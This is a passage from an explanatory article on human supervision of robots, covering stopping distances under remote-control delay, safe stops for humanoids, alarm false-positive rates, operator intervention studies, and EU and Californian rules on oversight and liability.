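Suppose the robot's hand is moving at 0.5 metres a second towards someone's arm. The picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 0.6 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive. The hand travels half a metre in that second. If a force limit in the robot's own controller acts within 10 milliseconds of contact, the hand travels at most 5 millimetres in that time.

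The hand then has to slow down. With a delay $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$, the total distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Braking at 5 metres per second squared adds 2.5 centimetres in both cases, so the total stopping distance is 52.5 centimetres when the remote operator stops the robot and 3 centimetres when the force limit does.

A better network would help only partly, because even if the picture and the command arrived instantly, the hand would still travel 30 centimetres while the operator reacted. Someone standing next to the robot with a stop button has the same reaction delay.

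Operators slow down to keep control when there is a delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. At 5 centimetres a second, the robot's hand would travel only 5 centimetres during the one-second delay, but it would need 12 seconds to reach a mug 60 centimetres away.

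Even 5 millimetres of travel before braking begins can be too far if the robot is pressing a person's finger against a counter. If the finger and robot arm together have a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 250 newtons over that distance, roughly the weight of 25 kilograms. At 0.1 metres a second, the robot travels only 1 millimetre before braking begins, and the force rises by 50 newtons. A robot near people therefore needs a speed limit as well as a force limit.

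The industrial standard ISO 10218-2:2025 also treats a trapped body part differently from one that the robot only pushes aside, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The standard limits both force and pressure, and the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and tools.

A remote operator can prevent harm that takes several seconds to develop and is visible on camera. If the robot carries the wrong mug towards a cupboard 2 metres away at 0.25 metres a second, the operator has 8 seconds to stop it. Collisions, pinched fingers, slipping grips and loss of balance happen too fast for the operator to prevent, so they need automatic limits.

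But automatic limits cover only what their sensors measure. A force limit won't stop a robot from gently pouring coffee over a laptop. It also wouldn't have stopped Tau's robot from cleaning the chest after the operator missed the instruction to leave it alone. Someone has to prevent these mistakes by watching the robot or marking a forbidden area beforehand.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

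When a factory arm loses power, brakes typically lock its joints and hold it in place. A standing humanoid can fall if it loses power, because it needs its motors to keep its balance.

For a rough idea of how quickly it would fall, treat the robot as a weight on a stick of length $h=0.7$ metres that pivots at the floor. A small lean $\theta_0$ grows as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{h/g}}\right),$$

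where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. A real robot would probably come down sooner, since its knees would give way.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a small factory cell around a Unitree G1 to find out how much of a safe stop they could assess with existing standards. A light curtain, a row of light beams, detects anyone who enters the open side. A safety controller then sends a stop command by radio. Engineers can calculate the reliability of this part of the stop as they do for ordinary machines.

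The final step in stopping an ordinary machine is a pair of switches that cut the power. In the humanoid cell, the balancing software has to bring the robot to a standstill and keep it upright, and nobody has established how often that software fails. Stopping too abruptly can also make the robot fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first.

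The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop moving, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response of the whole system at about 1.1 seconds. The distance between the light curtain and the danger follows from an ISO formula:

$$S=KT+C.$$

Here $T$ is the response time and $K$ is the speed of an approaching person, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second for walking. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the beams detect it. The walking term alone is 1.76 metres, more than the shorter side of the 3-by-1.5-metre cell. If the robot might be walking towards the curtain at 0.5 metres a second, that adds 55 centimetres.

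Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing at that moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict whether a stop would be safe during a known task. To train it, they started a simulator from states logged on a real robot, triggered the stop, and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. The network can warn that a stop would fail now, and can trigger one before the robot gets into a position from which it can't stop safely.

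In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), Long, Abbeel and colleagues trained a policy meant to stop a humanoid robot whatever it was doing before. It succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated starts taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres a second, and the limit was around 2 to 3 metres a second. Two networks estimate whether a stop will work. If either indicates that it might fail, the motors only resist movement, which damps the robot's fall.

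This check is very cautious about approving stops. Only 0.22 per cent of the stops it approved failed, and it approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that were going to fail. If both figures describe the simulated starts above, it approved about 113,000 stops and would have let the robot fall in roughly a third of the cases where it could have stayed upright. Those extra falls may be acceptable beside a conveyor belt but not when a toddler is nearby.

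ISO is drafting a safety standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. The draft excludes robots whose travel a remote operator controls entirely. It also excludes robots outside industrial workplaces, so it won't specify how a humanoid should stop in a home.

### Twenty-nine alarms an hour

An operator who can't watch every robot needs an alarm. Suppose a fleet performs 1,000 actions an hour and 1 per cent of them fail. A detector catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the successes. In an average hour:

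| | Actions | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Successes | 990 | 19.8 | 970.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28.8 | 971.2 |

The operator gets about 29 alarms in the hour. Only 9 of them are real, and one failure produces no alarm. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the operator spends about a quarter of the hour checking them.

In general, if a fraction $p$ of actions fail, the detector catches a fraction $s$ of the failures and falsely flags a fraction $f$ of the successes, the share of alarms that are real is

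$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

The share of alarms that are real falls as the robots improve. If one action in 1,000 fails, the operator still gets about 21 alarms an hour, but fewer than one is real. After 20 false alarms, many people would dismiss the next one without looking carefully, which is the kind of irony Bainbridge described. In the earlier example with ARMADA's detector, half the attempts failed, so most alarms were real.

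Reducing false alarms therefore matters more as failures become rarer. At the original failure rate, halving the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would make 48 per cent of the alarms real. Engineers can usually do this by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more failures. A lower threshold makes sense where a missed failure could injure someone, and a higher one where the result would be minor, such as a sock left on the floor.

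An alarm also has to come early enough for the operator to prevent the failure. A detector that recognises a dropped glass with perfect accuracy still raises the alarm too late to prevent the drop.

### When people step in

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide whether to step in when there is no alarm. Eleven novices, eleven people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot got into difficulty at a point the experimenters had chosen. Participants could step in once, by giving the robot a new location to drive to. The experimenters then continued the simulation to see whether the intervention had helped.

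Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who tended to give the robot time to free itself. The robot explored more ground after help from those two groups, but after a novice's intervention it explored about as much as it did with no help. Some novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel. Yet the novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators (6.8) and well above the intermediates (4.2).

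In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it drove back through a long tunnel it had already explored instead of exploring a short new one. Few participants noticed. An operator can easily see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but has to remember the map to notice that it is driving smoothly in the wrong direction.

All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred that the robot be the one to ask. But this robot would probably not have asked for help with its detour. The study was also small. Its analysis seems to treat all 108 interventions as independent although each person supplied four, so the reported significance levels overstate the certainty of the differences between groups.

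An operator watching several robots also has to decide where to look. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots working on separate tasks, with three camera views of each. Participants then replayed some of the moments when their gaze had moved and explained why. Some gaze patterns were common to many participants and others varied, so a screen layout that suits one operator may distract another. But the participants had nothing to correct, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught a failure in time.

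The lunar experiment tested divided attention by playing a spoken alert, such as "oxygen low", every 8 to 15 seconds and having participants press a particular button in response. The alerts slowed work with the rocks proportionally less under supervisory control than with the joystick, and participants answered them about as quickly and accurately in both modes. This suggests that supervision leaves some attention free, but answering an alert is easier than taking over an arm that is about to drop something. Endsley and Kiris's out-of-the-loop experiment is still the better guide to such takeovers.

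Explanations might help an operator take over, but experiments often measure their effect on trust instead. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better over time with an explanation. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also treats explanations as a way to repair trust. In its experiment, a robot that failed a quarter of its deliveries could respond with a short or long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

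After a robot fails, an operator sometimes needs to know what went wrong more than they need to regain trust in the robot. In Violette, Wu and colleagues' *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and then bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss. Seeing the robot succeed after a failure restored their willingness to rely on it. But a robot that fails one time in ten will follow a failure with two successes 81 per cent of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything. A message such as "the grip is slipping" would help an operator who is about to take over more than an apology would.

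### When the operator vanishes

A robot should stop moving when commands stop arriving. If a wheeled robot keeps following its last command to drive at 10 centimetres a second, it will travel 3 metres during a 30-second network failure. Engineers therefore give each movement command a short lifetime. If a command expires after 0.2 seconds, the robot travels 2 centimetres before it starts to brake.

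Ding and colleagues tested this on their humanoid by breaking the connection in four ways, three times each, including switching off the wireless access point and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes would still be fairly likely if one stop in ten failed.

A robot that loses contact with its operator while lifting a pan of hot oil should probably put the pan down before it waits, because standing still isn't always the safest response. For a named action, engineers can decide in advance whether the robot should finish, reverse or freeze, and store that choice with the action. In direct teleoperation, the robot may have no information about what the operator was trying to do, so it can usually only hold its position, or lower the load slowly if the space below is clear.

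A connection can also fail in one direction. If the video freezes while commands still get through, the operator may keep steering from a picture several seconds old. The screen should show the picture's age, and the robot should slow down or stop when its pictures stop reaching the operator. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any waiting commands, because "move forward" may have become dangerous. After any stop in Ding and colleagues' cell, a person has to confirm that the area is clear before work resumes.

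An impostor can send commands over a connection that works perfectly, so the robot needs to verify who sent each command and reject copies of old ones. Cryptographic signatures can prove that a message came from someone who holds the right key. The checksums that detect damaged messages aren't enough for this, since an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for a false command.

A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key would still pass that test, so the robot should also limit what a verified operator can do. An operator allowed to load a dishwasher doesn't need to be able to open the front door, enter a bedroom or raise the force limit. The most important limits belong in a part of the robot that remote commands can't change.

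If the robot detects an impostor, it should ignore further commands from that source, stop safely, and alert the owner through another channel. The people in the room also need a stop control that doesn't depend on the network. It makes sense to let anyone nearby stop the robot but let only a verified person restart it. A prankster could then keep interrupting the cleaning, but that is much less dangerous than having a robot that only a distant operator can stop.

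## Legal duties to supervise, and who is responsible

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require many robots to have some of the controls described above. It replaces a 2006 directive and places most duties on manufacturers. Machines already on the market under the old rules may stay on sale.

### Supervisors and drivers

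The regulation's rules on supervision cover autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that move around to do their work and have a mode in which they perform all their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. This could include a wheeled robot that restocks shelves alone, but not an arm bolted to a counter, because the arm stays in one place.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a remote link that lets a person follow its work without watching all the time. The link must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, current or imminent, that needs their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

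The supervisor can use this link only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. If a mop is about to hit a vase, they can stop the robot but can't steer it around the vase. Someone who steers is a "driver", the regulation's term for an operator responsible for a machine's movement, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The time limit has the same purpose as the expiring commands described earlier.

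If Tau Robotics operated in Europe, its operator might be a supervisor while the robot vacuumed and a driver while it made a bed. When one control position is in use, the machine must disable all others except stop controls, so a customer with a tablet couldn't steer the robot at the same time as the operator.

One provision of the regulation allows the supervisor to act, including to stop the machine, only while they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this provision would disable the remote stop button when the picture freezes. But the regulation also forbids anything that impedes stopping and requires that a network failure not create a hazard. A robot that stops itself as soon as the picture fails would avoid the conflict.

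The regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which addresses Bainbridge's concern about long periods of watching. Where relevant, a robot designed for varying levels of autonomy must also communicate to its operators "what it is going to do and why". A line of text could be enough for a named action. A learned policy that outputs only movements has no such text, so its maker would have to add a planner or a preview.

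These rules may not cover some home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid like NEO counts as a household appliance. The exclusion is less likely to apply if a cleaning company owns the robot and brings it to customers' homes.

### Article 14 and the 2026 changes

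The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the overseer's role in more detail. Its *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the article sets out five capabilities. The person must be able to:

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
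2. stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The experiments on vigilance and takeovers described earlier give reason to doubt that people can always do this. Under Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

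A robot that contains AI can be high-risk for only two reasons. The first is that its use is on a list that includes biometric identification and the selection of job applicants, but not cleaning or cooking. The second is that the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. AI used only for automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that detects people and stops a kitchen robot's arm is clearly a safety component. The policy that moves the arm is harder to classify, because its purpose is automation but its failure could tip a hot pan over someone. Separate limits on speed and force wouldn't stop hot oil from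 spilling, though the maker might argue that they make the policy's failures harmless.

The Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The bigger change for robots is that the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Article 14 is not one of them, so it won't directly bind a maker whose robot is high-risk only because it is a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and several other articles, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it.

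According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change removes AI that protects workers from the direct scope of the Act's strict requirements. The change needn't cause further delay, since the AI Act's duties for other products also start in August 2028. But the level of protection now depends on the rules the Commission writes. The AI Act articles those rules must reflect don't include Article 26, so the duty to give overseers training and authority may not carry over to machinery. Separate EU law already requires employers to train workers who use work equipment.

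A home robot that counts as radio equipment instead of machinery remains under the AI Act itself. But under the Omnibus, needing an outside assessment only because of radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk. A household humanoid could therefore be subject to fewer explicit oversight duties than a warehouse robot, even though it works around children.

### Standards for factory robots

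Laws set general goals such as a "safe state", and technical standards explain how to meet them. Standards are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one the EU has officially recognised, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition replaced the one from 2011. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the company that installs it with tools, fences and sensors. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates guidance on contact between robots and people, which ISO had published separately.

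ISO 10218 has long had rules for a person who steers a robot arm from close by with a teach pendant. In the usual manual mode, the robot's hand may move at no more than 25 centimetres a second, so it travels at most 15 centimetres if the person takes 0.6 seconds to react. The person must hold a switch in its middle position, and the arm stops if they let go or clench their hand. While they have control, a command from elsewhere can't start the arm.

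Until ISO publishes 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that must balance, the maker of a factory humanoid has to rely more on its own risk assessment to show that the robot can stop safely. Outside industry, ISO 13482 from 2014 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants.

### Training for remote assistants

California regulates the people who drive or assist driverless vehicles remotely. In a background paper, the California State Assembly (2026) calls the changes of 28 April 2026 the most significant update to the state's regulations since it first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the changes set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. A remote driver steers the vehicle, while an assistant gives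 it information or advice, as Waymo's staff do. The 2018 rules on driverless testing already required a two-way communication link with the vehicle, monitored by the manufacturer.

Manufacturers must now also report system failures and immobilised vehicles. These reports could reveal backlogs like the one during San Francisco's power cut. If public safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive.

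The rules place much of the responsibility for a vehicle's behaviour on the company. Inside Global Tech reports that since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. But the rules apply only to road vehicles, so they require no training for someone who steers a humanoid robot through a flat.

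### A broken glass door

Suppose a technician at a robot company teaches an action called "open cupboard" by steering a robot to pull open a hinged door. Months later, the owner of another robot asks it for a plate. A language model chooses "open cupboard" for a cabinet with a sliding glass door. A remote operator supervising four robots sees the action's name and a camera picture, and approves it after two seconds. The robot pulls, the glass breaks, and a guest cuts her hand.

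The guest could claim that the operator was negligent. A court would ask what a reasonably careful operator would have done with the same picture and the same amount of time. In many countries, the employer has to pay for harm that employees cause through carelessness at work, but the operator may still be disciplined or, after a serious accident, prosecuted.

A claim against the maker may be easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The guest wouldn't have to prove negligence, but she would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She could argue that "open cupboard" needed a precondition that the door be hinged. The maker might reply that the operator's approval was the safeguard, but approval given in two seconds from a small picture is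 a weak safeguard. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The language model's supplier could also be liable if the model was a defective component.

The technician taught a movement that was right for a hinged door. The mistake was making it available for other doors without a check, and the company that runs the library is better placed than the technician to prevent that.

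The owner only asked for a plate, so a claim against them could succeed only if they had been careless, for example by ignoring an instruction to keep guests away from the robot. Their liability would be less clear if they had taught the robot the action. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and other conditions are met. Teaching a new action to a robot sold as teachable probably doesn't qualify, so the manufacturer couldn't easily argue that the owner had turned the robot into a different product.

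### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

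The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 both supports this argument and shows its limits. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, because investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But they also criticised Uber's safety oversight, and the car's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly.

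The operator in the cupboard example had even less control because they neither taught nor chose the movement. If they approve an action every 20 seconds, they make 1,440 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one action in 500 is unsuitable, they have to catch about three per shift, and the company can name them as the person who approved any they miss.

A log of who commanded each movement can establish who did what, but not who was responsible, so it is only a partial reply to Elish. Here it would show that the technician supplied the movement, the model selected it and the operator approved it, which is much better than relying on memory. A court would still have to decide who should have prevented the accident. An incomplete log could even make the problem worse, because an entry that reads "approved by operator 14" suggests that the operator made an informed choice.

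To be fair to the operator, the log has to include the conditions under which they acted:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The source of each command: a person, a model or a stored action, with its version and teacher | Who shaped and chose the movement |
| Under shared control, both commands and their weights | Whether the computer overruled the person |
| The pictures, text and warnings on the operator's screen, and the pictures' age | What the operator could have known |
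| The times of each request, approval, takeover and handback, and the other robots waiting | Whether the operator had time to judge |
| The robot's measured movements and forces, and any automatic stops | Whether the robot carried out the command correctly |

The clocks at both ends must also agree. If they differ by an unknown amount of up to 0.3 seconds, the log can't prove that an operator pressed "stop" 0.2 seconds before the glass broke.

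The Machinery Regulation requires much less. Makers of robots designed for varying levels of autonomy must enable a record of the decisions made by software-based safety systems, and this record must be kept for a year. A separate log covers versions of safety software and "interventions" for five years, though "intervention" here probably means a change to the system rather than an operator taking over. If the glass broke at a force below the robot's safety limit, both records might omit the model's choice and the operator's approval.

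Both records also exist only to prove to a national authority that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The guest would probably need a court order to see them, and so would the operator if their employer held the only copy. An independent body could keep a second copy, but it would then hold video from inside people's homes.
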